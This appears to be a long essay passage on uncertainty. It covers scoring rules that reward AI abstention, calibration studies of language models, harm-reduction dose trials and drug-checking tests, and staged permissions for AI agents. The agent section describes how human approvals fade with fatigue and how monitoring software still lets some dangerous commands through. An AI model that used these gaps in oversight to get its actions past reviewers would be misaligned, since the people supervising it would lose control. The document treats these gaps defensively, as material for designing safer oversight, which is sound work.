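Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

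$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$. At 60% it should decline, because its expected score from answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. Under this rule the cautious model in the example scores 60, and the guesser scores $70 - 30 \times 3 = -20$.

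In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, asking each model 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. The team then added a line to each question stating that declining would earn half credit, which gives the same incentive as a one-point penalty for mistakes. Under scoring with that penalty, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

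All four models declined more often as the stated reward for declining rose, but not often enough. When the rewards were equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model without the safeguard scored below zero on the penalty scale, so it would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time. Newer models may be better at judging when to decline. Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, already take abstention into account in their scoring, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

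A fair scoring rule still needs a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a model earns 0.15 for a right answer and loses 0.85 for a wrong one. The paper points out that this gives the model an incentive to abstain when it should, but not the knowledge of when that is. A model that puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is really 60% will answer and, on average, lose points.

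### Words, percentages and intervals

An AI system that does answer can express its doubt in words, as a percentage or as a range. Words work reasonably well if they match the model's internal confidence. In the experiment that tested longer explanations, Steyvers and colleagues also showed their 179 participants answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident in the answers when the opening expressed more certainty.

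Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's low, medium or high internal confidence. In this subset, people judged the answers more accurately, in both calibration and discrimination. The three phrases worked much like dose classes, since each named a range of a measured quantity. However, selecting responses afterwards provides weaker evidence than giving people matched wording from the start. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not improve, because they could see that the model might be wrong but didn't know a better answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same obstacle in an earlier experiment, where people struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

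By default, models match words to confidence much less well. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time. The hedges had an AUC of 0.56 for predicting errors, barely better than chance. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that explicit instructions or further training improve the match, although people differ in how much doubt they read into the same phrase.

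The percentages models give for their confidence are coarse bands that look like exact figures. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that these percentages cluster on a few values and that models tend to be overconfident at the one they use most. For GPT-5.2, the gap between confidence and accuracy at that value averaged 10 percentage points across three sets of questions.

The figures may not even behave like probabilities. If only one of four options can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, the total averaged roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The average was lower but still too high, at roughly 135% to 243%, when the prompt presented the answer as the user's.

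A model can express uncertainty about a quantity by giving a range and the probability that it contains the true value. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of a future shortage of silver. The ranges should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Models gave wider ranges where their estimates were worse, so the width of a range was some indication of how accurate the estimate was. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

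A model could reach 90% coverage by giving very wide ranges. To discourage this, Qin and Andriushchenko use a score that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. If the true value is 32, a range of 20 to 40 scores 20, its width. A range of 10 to 30 scores $20 + 20 \times 2 = 60$. A range of 1 to 100 contains the true value but scores 99. The benchmark applies the formula to logarithms so that questions with answers in the millions do not outweigh those with answers in the tens.

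*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that when smaller, older models were asked for more certainty, their ranges did not become more reliable. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained the true value 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. The team largely fixed the coverage by checking each model's ranges against 500 questions with known answers, measuring how far the true values fell outside, and using that to set a fixed margin to add to all its later ranges. This works if the new questions resemble the old ones. Because every range gets the same margin, the method corrects general overconfidence but doesn't show which answers are doubtful.

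### Ranges and reasons against a single percentage

How readers understand a confidence display matters as much as how the system calculates it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

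Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw labels, percentages, source indicators or nothing beside a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The displays had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Changing a percentage to a label is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

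For quantities, a range with a stated reason would probably still be more useful than a single figure with a percentage. "20, with 70% confidence" gives the chance of a mistake but not its size, which matters to someone deciding how much to take or how heavily to load a shelf. The reason also helps the reader choose a suitable check, as the three versions of substance X illustrate. Nobody appears to have tested labels that name the cause of doubt against plain percentages, so this is an inference from how dose tables work and from the weaknesses of percentages. It also assumes ranges wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty, which models do not yet reliably produce. For names and yes-or-no answers, which can't be given as ranges, there is better evidence for the three matched phrases from Steyvers's experiment.

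### Keeping "tentative" from spreading

A "tentative" label is informative only if some answers go without it. A developer worried about complaints could attach it to everything, and each individual label would be easy to defend. Scoring can make that costly. Suppose a test treats "tentative" as a claim of 50% confidence and an unlabelled answer as a claim of 90%, and uses the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A tentative answer always scores 0.25. An unlabelled answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

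$$0.01\,p + 0.81\,(1-p) = 0.81 - 0.80\,p$$

The two expected penalties are equal at $p = 0.70$. An answer that is 85% likely to be right should go without the label, because its expected penalty is 0.13 without it and 0.25 with it. An answer that is 50% likely to be right should carry the label, because its expected penalty would otherwise be 0.41.

Announcing such a rule to a model may not be enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave Kalai's rule to twelve versions of small open models. Adding one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes, so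 their apparent caution was a false positive by Shulgin's test for a threshold effect.

Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate this themselves, and they still barely took the threshold into account. The larger models in Kalai's experiment did respond to the threshold, so this may be mainly a weakness of small models. Moon's method is useful for testing any label, because a tester can change the stakes or the strength of the evidence and check whether the label appears or disappears in response.

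Developers could also have separate software, rather than the model, attach the label whenever measured confidence falls below a cut-off. Moon tried this for abstention, and it made the models' behaviour consistent, since a higher cut-off could never lead to more answers. But when Moon adjusted the confidence measure on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a cut-off of 0.75 than simply offering "I abstain" as an option. A cut-off that works for trivia may therefore be wrong for questions about building materials.

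Requiring a reason with each label would also discourage overuse. "Tentative: three reports, none with a tested sample" is harder to attach to every answer than "tentative" alone, and a reader can dispute it. A model could still invent plausible reasons, so software would need to count the reports and check for tested samples in the retrieved sources, not rely on the model's description of them.

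### A range for the wall anchor

The question about the wall anchor leaves out the type of wall, and AI systems handle such omissions badly. *Wrong with Confidence* examined 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context. Only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the gap first. When answering required guessing what the user meant, more than half of the answers were wrong.

Erowid's separate dose tables for swallowing and snorting suggest a better layout. An AI system could give separate load ranges for plasterboard, brick and old plaster walls, and say which one it has no good figures for. Readers would see at once that they need to find out what their wall is made of, without having to interpret a confidence score.

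If the system gives one range, say 10 to 30 kg, it should explain why the range is that wide. If the range covers different wall materials, the shelf-builder can drill a small hole, identify the material and use the narrower range for it. If anchors hold differently within the same wall because of damp board or an oversized hole, only a load test of this particular anchor would show how much it can hold, even when the material is known. If the system has only collected conflicting figures from websites, 10 kg is not a safe minimum, and the shelf-builder should look for the manufacturer's data.

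How sure the system should be before giving any figure depends on what happens if the shelf falls. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that an invented capacity limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. A threshold of 0.5 might do for a shelf of postcards. A mistake then loses 1 point, and a system that is 95% likely to be right can expect $0.95 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.90$ points for answering. The threshold might be 0.99 for a shelf over a cot, where a mistake loses 99 points and the same answer has an expected score of $0.95 - 0.05 \times 99 = -4$. Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the system would have to ask what the shelf will hold and who will be underneath it.

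## Small first trials: "start low, go slow"

A dose table cannot show how strong a particular powder is or how a particular person will react to it. Someone can learn a little about both by taking a small amount and waiting for its effect before deciding whether to take more. This rule, "start low, go slow", is a form of sequential testing, in which a small exposure provides information while the person can still avoid a larger one.

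### From cautious prescribing to the 1986 protocol

Doctors use the same slogan, particularly for older patients. The New Zealand prescribing service bpacnz listed it in 2008 among its principles for treating elderly people. *10 Principles of Geriatric Psychiatry* explains that ageing changes how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes medicines, and that older people are more likely to take several at once and to find the side effects intolerable.

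The same paper extends the slogan to "Start Low, Go Slow, But Do Not Stop", because doctors who fear side effects tend to leave patients on doses too low to work. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Hypertension in Older Adults* describes a similar problem with blood pressure drugs. Each increase requires another appointment, so a patient may stay on the first treatment even when it isn't working. The review also cites a large study in which the odds of a serious fall were 36% higher just after people started a blood pressure drug, though the link did not last beyond 15 days. A trial period is most useful when harm appears early, as it did in that study.

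Slow increases seem to make some medicines easier to tolerate. *Efficacy and tolerability of perampanel in patients with seizures* pooled studies of an epilepsy drug in ordinary practice. When doctors raised the dose slowly, 12% of patients stopped the drug because of adverse effects, compared with 30% when doctors raised it quickly. These patients were not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Part of the benefit of slow increases can come from the body adapting. *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury* describes animal experiments in which a period on a low dose of one drug made the immune system tolerate it and prevented later liver injury. In patients, slow increases reduce severe reactions to some drugs but do not eliminate them.

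In *A Protocol for the Evaluation of New Psychoactive Drugs in Man*, Shulgin, Shulgin and Jacob (1986) described how they chose a starting dose for a drug that no one had ever taken. They made each compound themselves and confirmed its structure and purity. They used its closest chemical relatives to estimate several amounts that were likely to have no effect, and began with the lowest, or lower still if they had doubts. If nothing happened, they raised the amount in small steps. A second person tried the drug only after the first had felt a clear but manageable effect, and about twelve experienced volunteers tried it later.

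They wrote that "there is no completely safe procedure" for choosing the first amount. The method relies on their belief that very few drugs are dangerous at active doses without giving some warning at a threshold dose. They also pointed out that tolerance can build up even when a person feels nothing, so increasing doses may all seem inactive. They left gaps between trials to reduce this risk.

Shulgin and colleagues reported that no member of the group had come to physical or mental harm, apart from occasional distress that passed. This is their own account of a small circle of experienced friends who knew what they were taking. Someone with a bag of unidentified powder can copy the small steps but has no known related compound from which to estimate a starting dose.

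### Trying a new batch

*Toots, tastes and tester shots* (Mars, Ondocsin and Ciccarone, 2018) reports interviews with 91 people who injected heroin in five US states. A minority described sampling a batch before taking a full dose. Some took a little and waited, while others asked or watched someone who had already used the same batch. They often did this because an injection can't be undone. One man said, "you can always put more in, but can't take it out".

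A dealer's reputation could replace a trial. One man in Chicago sampled heroin from unfamiliar sellers but not from his regular one, because he trusted the product to be consistent. Sampling could also go wrong, as when a man in Massachusetts nearly overdosed on what he had meant as a small test. He later came to believe the heroin had contained fentanyl.

A trial's result applies only to the batch tested. In *Strategies used to reduce harms associated with fentanyl exposure*, a study of drug users in the rural United States, a man from Illinois described trying a very small amount of each new batch while his companions assumed it was the same as last week's. Focus groups in *There's No Heroin Around Anymore. It's All Fentanyl* had mixed feelings about small trials, and the people who favoured them were generally thinking of times when their tolerance was low, such as after leaving jail.

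### What a trial of substance X can catch

Suppose the label on a powder states how much of it makes one dose of an invented substance, X. A person begins to notice an effect at 0.5 doses of X, and harm begins at 4 doses. The powder may be stronger than the label states, so let its true strength be $m$ times the labelled strength. The person first takes a tenth of the labelled amount, which delivers $0.1m$ doses instead of the $m$ doses in the full amount.

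The person notices the trial if $0.1m \ge 0.5$, which means $m \ge 5$. The trial does harm if $0.1m \ge 4$, which means $m \ge 40$. The full amount does harm if $m \ge 4$.

| True strength compared with the label | Effect of the trial | Effect of then taking the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 times | None noticed | No harm |
| From 4 up to 5 times | None noticed | Harm |
| From 5 up to 40 times | Noticed, no harm | Harm, unless the person heeds the warning |
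| 40 times or more | Harm | Harm |

The trial gives a safe warning over a wide range of strengths. But if the drug is between 4 and 5 times its labeled strength, the person feels nothing, is falsely reassured, and goes on to take a harmful amount.

A larger trial would close this gap at a price. If the trial is a fraction $f$ of the labelled amount, it gives a safe warning when

$$\frac{0.5}{f} \le m < \frac{4}{f}$$

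With a trial of one eighth, the range runs from 4 to 32 times the label. The person no longer misses any harmful strength, but the trial itself now does harm from 32 times the label instead of 40. The top of the range is always 8 times the bottom, whatever the size of the trial, because harm begins at 8 times the amount a person can notice.

Going slowly closes the gap without a larger first trial. If a tenth has no effect, the person can try half the labelled amount before the full one. At strengths from 4 to 5 times the label, that half delivers 2 to 2.5 expected doses, which feels stronger than a full dose should but stays below the harmful level of 4. Even if none of the first tenth has worn off, the total is at most 3. The rule has both parts because the low start protects against very strong powder, while the intermediate steps reveal powder that is moderately too strong.

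### When a small trial misleads

The calculation assumes that a harmful amount is much larger than a noticeable one. Suppose X has a steep response, with harm beginning at 1.2 expected doses. A trial of a tenth of a dose then gives a safe warning only if the powder is from 5 up to 12 times as strong as its label, and it misses dangerous powders from 1.2 up to 5 times as strong. A powder twice as strong as its label would have no noticeable effect in the trial but would harm the person who then took the full amount.

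A person also learns little from feeling nothing if the drug has not had time to work. If X takes three hours to work and the person waits one, even a very strong powder will seem weak. PsychonautWiki's *Responsible drug use* recommends small first amounts but warns that starting too low can frustrate people into carelessly taking more. It also recommends an "allergy test", which means taking a tiny amount and waiting several hours for an unusual reaction. This could reveal some sensitivities, but not a reaction that develops only after repeated use.

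When a powder is unevenly mixed, a small trial may not show how strong the rest of the bag is. The pinch a person tries may come from a weak part and the full dose from a strong part, and waiting longer after the trial would not help.

Repeating small amounts of some substances is dangerous. Suppose someone takes 0.7 of an expected dose of the steeper X three times, and half of the drug in the body clears before each repeat. The amount in the body rises from 0.7 to 1.05 and then to 1.225, above the harmful level of 1.2, although each amount would have been harmless alone. In the San Francisco AIDS Foundation's *Why won’t AI give safer use tips for GHB?* (2026), a substance use counsellor writes that the maxim fits GHB, a depressant drug, badly because taking several small doses close together is unsafe. The response is also steep, with little difference between an enjoyable amount and one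 that causes unconsciousness. The counsellor advises people disappointed by the effect to wait until the drug has left the body rather than top it up.

### How many clean answers are enough?

The nearest equivalent for AI advice is to try the advice on a small part of the task that the user can undo. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system to correct 1,000 customer addresses. The owner can keep a copy of the original file, let the system correct a few entries, and compare them with the customers' order forms. This small start helps only by providing information. It doesn't make the system's later mistakes less harmful, whereas a patient's body may adapt to a medicine as the dose slowly increases.

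A few correct entries provide surprisingly little information. If the system gets a share $p$ of the entries wrong and its mistakes are independent, the chance of finding no mistakes among $n$ randomly chosen entries is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of entries contain an error, a check of ten entries will find none about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The owner has to check 59 entries to bring that chance below 5%, or 74 if they overlook one mistake in five. Checking ten entries is therefore more useful for detecting a terrible system than for confirming a good one, because ten clean entries rule out only error rates above about 26% by the same 5% standard.

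How many checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which examines how to measure the time AI saves, shows that a worker should stop checking only when the error rate is low enough for the stakes. Suppose checking an address takes a minute and catches any mistake, and a misdirected parcel would waste an hour. Checking then saves time on average as long as more than one address in 60 is wrong. By the same standard, the owner needs 179 clean checks to rule out an error rate that high. People who trust the system too much stop earlier, finish faster and let more errors through, so a study that measures only time would make them look like the most successful users.

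### Easy successes and hard tasks

AI mistakes often cluster, much as a drug can collect in one part of a badly mixed powder. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 addresses are wrong, and all 50 are among 100 foreign addresses with unusual formats. If the file begins with domestic addresses, checking the first ten, or even the first 59, will find no mistakes. Checking five of the foreign addresses at random would find at least one mistake about 97% of the time, because half of them are wrong. The owner should therefore start with the entries most likely to be wrong.

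This is difficult because AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. In surveys for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw how a model had answered one question and judged how it would do on another. One participant reasoned, "This question is just math, it should know". That reasoning would work well for a person who had passed a mathematics course, but it is less reliable for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

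Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people's reliance on an AI tool depends on which tasks it gets wrong. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The mistakes were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, even though the two patterns should lead a user to expect failures on different kinds of diagrams.

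Early successes can also make people trust a system when it is wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation with an AI assistant. When an assistant that was always right disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. In the fifth, the researchers had the assistant argue for a false answer with some of these participants, and 96% accepted it. Among participants whose assistant had previously been right only half the time, 71% accepted a false answer. These two groups had only 24 and 21 people, and participants had felt unsure about the final question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

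The 80% in the first conversation suggests that people trusted the assistant from the start and mainly needed evidence to trust it less. When they saw bad results, their acceptance of the assistant that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations. A good record made no difference without this feedback, so a trial of AI advice needs an outcome the user can see, just as a trial of a drug needs time for the effect to begin.

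### Giving agents permission in stages

AI agents, which act for the user, may edit files, send messages or spend money, so they can do damage before anyone reads an answer. One way to apply "start low, go slow" is to let an agent read files without changing them, then work on a copy, and only later edit the originals.

Software practitioners already tend to prefer giving AI agents limited access. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Deletion made 69.2% more reluctant, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Trust based on experience or reputation made 57.0% more willing to grant permission, and 33.6% said they had become less careful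 over time.

People can trust an agent and still pay attention to what it does. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the company's text. These users had changed from approving everything in advance to watching for trouble, although interruptions alone do not show whether they caught the mistakes that mattered. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became significantly less willing to grant an agent access after it had made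 a mistake.

Asking people to approve each step becomes less effective as harmless requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in a permission request while working on coding tasks. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Separate software that looks for irreversible, destructive or out-of-bounds actions blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the software developer Simon Willison points out that 11% still got through.

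Formal schemes for staged delegation must account for this fatigue. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent more freedom one skill at a time. The agent first observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full. Next it prepares work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally it acts alone under monitoring. Each promotion beyond the drafting stage requires a low and falling rate of corrections, plus a person's explicit consent. If quality drops, the system withdraws freedom automatically. Separating skills makes sense because an agent's success at drafting emails is weak evidence that it can issue refunds correctly.

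A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If an agent gets 10 of 100 outputs wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes will make nine corrections, but one who catches 10% will make only one, and the agent will look ready for promotion. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known mistakes. If the reviewer catches 2 of 10 planted mistakes and corrects one real one, there were probably about five real ones. Their small pilot, based on their company's product, tested how to keep output quality high, not whether staged promotion prevents harm.

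An agent can also change after it has earned permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a new model, prompt or tool may make an earlier grant of authority inappropriate. Similarly, the man in Illinois treats each batch as new. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent keep its permissions only while measures of trust remain high enough, and lose them automatically if its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. This rule would respond to visible trouble, but an updated agent may need a new trial before any appears.

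Singapore's official framework for AI agents similarly recommends limiting agents' access to what the task requires and introducing them gradually according to risk, as described in Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework also warns that people may trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past. Staged delegation can encourage such overtrust, since every stage ends with a record of success.

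### Actions with no small first step

A small first trial works if the action can be divided or reversed. A person can't undo a dose of a drug, but can take part of it and keep the rest. A computer file may be hard to change in part, but a user with a copy can restore it. Sending a resignation letter usually allows neither, because a person can't partly resign and retracting the letter may not restore the job. "Start low, go slow" doesn't help with advice to send one, so any checking has to happen beforehand.

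It is not always obvious which actions an agent can reverse. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts saving a change to a code repository, which keeps earlier versions, with sending commands to an industrial chemical process. Many cases lie between these. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. In their experiments, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. The sorting was itself uncertain, since only 75 of the 148 cases for which an AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings matched the original labels.

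Imperfect classes can still direct attention to the right actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that used these classes by replaying recorded agent runs. In 29 runs, they could link an attack to a particular action. The guard asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. With so few extra interruptions, people might pay more attention to the important ones, though the replayed runs could not test that.

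Often an agent's work can't be undone simply because nobody has built a way to undo it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over time, found some way of rolling back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to reverse effects outside the system, such as a payment, were rarer still. A user who plans to "try it and see" should first find out whether an undo function exists, and ideally test it once on something unimportant.

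### The anchor that holds today

A shelf-builder can test a wall anchor by gradually loading it past the weight it will have to carry, with nobody underneath. The same approach would be reckless with a drug. If the anchor comes out, the builder has damaged a little plaster and learned that the AI system's figure was wrong for this wall. If it holds, they know it can carry that weight today.

In July 2006, part of a suspended concrete ceiling in a Boston road tunnel fell onto a car and killed a passenger. The contractor had hired a firm to test all the ceiling's anchors within days of installation. According to ENR's *Collapse report stirs debate on epoxies*, the anchors passed but kept slipping under the constant load. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the epoxy holding them had poor resistance to creep, which is slow deformation under a steady load. An investigator quoted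 by Insurance Journal (2007) said the epoxy had acceptable short-term strength but could not support much lower loads over a long period. A heavier test load on the first day might have made the engineers more confident without revealing the problem.

Most shelves hang from plastic or metal plugs, not glued anchors, but a plug in soft or damp plasterboard may also loosen over time. An AI system that recommends a load test should say that the test measures only immediate strength. The shelf-builder could draw a pencil line on the wall along the top of the bracket, load the shelf lightly at first, and check a few weeks later for a gap between the two. This would reveal slow slipping if someone remembers to check and the anchor doesn't give way suddenly.

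## Chemical tests and what a negative result means

Taking a small amount first can warn someone that a powder is too strong, but it is a poor way to find out which drug the powder is or what else it contains. People use chemical tests for that. They can do some at home within minutes, while others need a drug-checking service with laboratory instruments. Each test can catch only certain errors, and it is easy to take a negative result for one substance as a sign that the whole bag is safe.

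### Reagents, strips and laboratory instruments

To do a reagent test, a person puts a little of the drug on a plate, adds a drop of chemical and compares the colour with the one expected for the drug they think they bought. A wrong colour is good evidence that the sample is not what the seller claimed, but the right colour is weaker evidence that it is, because several substances can produce the same colour. Piercey and colleagues explain that reagents cannot show purity or strength, that colours may vary with a drug's concentration or chemical form, and that some newer drugs have no reagent.

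Reagent tests are particularly weak at identifying mixtures. A review by Canada's Drug Agency, *Drug-Checking Technologies to Detect Compositions of Unregulated Substance Samples*, includes an Italian study that compared reagent results from night-time events with laboratory analysis. The reagents correctly identified 78% to 100% of samples of six common drugs, but none of the samples that combined drugs in roughly equal parts or contained no active drug.

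A second reagent helps only if it reacts differently from the first. Suppose that of 100 bags sold as substance X, 80 contain X, 15 contain Y and 5 contain Z. The first reagent turns the same colour with X and Y but a different colour with Z. A bag that produces the colour expected for X cannot contain Z, so the chance that it contains X rises from 80% to 84%. A second reagent that also turns the same colour with X and Y leaves the chance at 84%, even though the person now has two matching results. A reagent that distinguishes X from Y would show which one the bag contains, unless it contains a new drug that nobody has tried with either reagent.

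A test strip gives a yes-or-no result for one drug or drug family. The user dissolves some of the sample in water and dips the strip. Coloured antibodies, proteins that bind to molecules of a certain shape, move along the strip and make a test line visible by sticking to it. If the target drug is in the water, it binds to the antibodies first and the test line does not appear. A control line shows that the strip worked. Two lines therefore mean negative, and the control line alone means positive.

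In *Analytical performance and visual evaluation of fentanyl and xylazine test strips*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that a line on these strips means the reverse of a line on a home pregnancy test. Even a faint test line counts as negative, so an untrained reader could easily get the result backwards. Observers in their study could read the strips in daylight, under indoor lights and by a phone's torch, but not in a dark room, so nightclubs are not ideal places to use them.

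Drug-checking services often use infrared spectroscopy, which compares how a sample absorbs infrared light with how known substances do. It can identify several ingredients at once but tends to miss those present in small amounts. In two studies in the Canadian review, strips detected fentanyl or benzodiazepines at concentrations of 2% to 5%, whereas infrared instruments detected them only above 10%.

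Mass spectrometry is much more sensitive. The instrument gives the sample's molecules an electric charge, sorts them by mass and compares the result with a library of known substances. The laboratory that confirms results for a Los Angeles drug-checking programme has libraries covering more than 1,300 substances (Molina, Friedman and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the real-world performance of xylazine test strips for community-based drug checking*). Measuring the amount of each drug takes a further analysis, which the programme could do only when it had enough of the sample. Even the best laboratory can test only the portion it receives, and it may struggle to identify a substance missing from its library.

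### How accurate are the strips?

Two figures describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of samples containing the target drug that test positive. Specificity is the share of samples without the drug that test negative.

Fentanyl test strips are fairly accurate. In the studies that Canada's Drug Agency reviewed, their sensitivity for fentanyl itself ranged from 87.5% to 100% and their specificity from about 89% to 98%. They were less reliable for some of fentanyl's chemical relatives. The agency rated all 18 accuracy studies in the review as having a high risk of bias in sample selection, because the studies used whatever samples people or police provided.

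The results for xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers often mix with fentanyl, are much less consistent. NUAA's *How Well Do Drug Test Strips Actually Perform?*, a summary by an Australian drug users' organisation, reports that a drug-checking service in Ontario found two brands of strip were right 91% and 93% of the time. Molina and colleagues compared another brand with mass spectrometry on 333 samples containing fentanyl. The strips detected xylazine in only 34 of the 63 samples that contained it (54% sensitivity). Their specificity was 87%, and most of the false positives came from samples containing lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

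Low xylazine concentrations in the drugs probably explain part of the difference. Among the Los Angeles samples in which the team could measure xylazine, 78% contained less than 1% by weight. Some had so little that the manufacturer would not expect the strip to react. Molina and colleagues note that calling these results false negatives assumes such traces matter to health, which nobody yet knows. However, the strips also missed xylazine in many samples above the stated limit, so low concentrations are not the whole explanation.

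Sensitivity also varies by brand and batch. Of the three fentanyl strips that Wu and colleagues tested, the least sensitive needed a concentration 32 times as high as the most sensitive did, according to their detailed results. They also cite an earlier study in which some of the five batches tested from one brand needed ten times the stated concentration to react. A general figure such as "fentanyl strips are 95% accurate" may therefore not apply to the strip a person is using.

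It is hard for one strip to detect many related drugs, such as nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids. In *Evaluation of nitazene immunoassay test strips for rapid in-situ detection of nitazene*, Marland, Nisbet and Nic Daéid (2025) tested a widely distributed strip on 36 nitazenes. It detected 28, but the concentration needed for detection varied 400-fold from one nitazene to another. They found no consistent way to predict this from a drug's chemical structure, so they recommend testing the strips on each new nitazene.

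Caffeine, a common cutting agent, can cause false positives on the nitazene strip at high concentrations. In the original trials, none of 93 other drugs and cutting agents set the strip off. After harm reduction services reported suspicious results with street heroin, Marland and colleagues tested three seized heroin samples that contained no nitazenes and found that the test line had faded almost to nothing. The samples contained more concentrated caffeine than the original trials had tested. Adding more water reduces the interference from caffeine, but it also dilutes any nitazene, perhaps below the level the strip can detect, which would give a false negative.

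### New drugs that the strips miss

Even an accurate strip can become less useful when the market changes. In February 2026, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) warned about orphines, a family of synthetic opioids that neither fentanyl strips nor nitazene strips detect. UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026) counts eleven orphines reported by 14 countries, nine of them in 2024 and 2025.

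The timing suggests that regulation contributed to the shift from nitazenes to orphines. China placed the nitazenes as a group under legal control in July 2025. Since then, the US forensic laboratory CFSRE (2026) has detected nitazenes less often and orphines, chiefly cychlorphine, more often. If producers did switch in response, they also moved from drugs that the existing strips often detect to drugs that the strips always miss. They may not have intended this, since strips and drug laws are both based on lists of known drugs.

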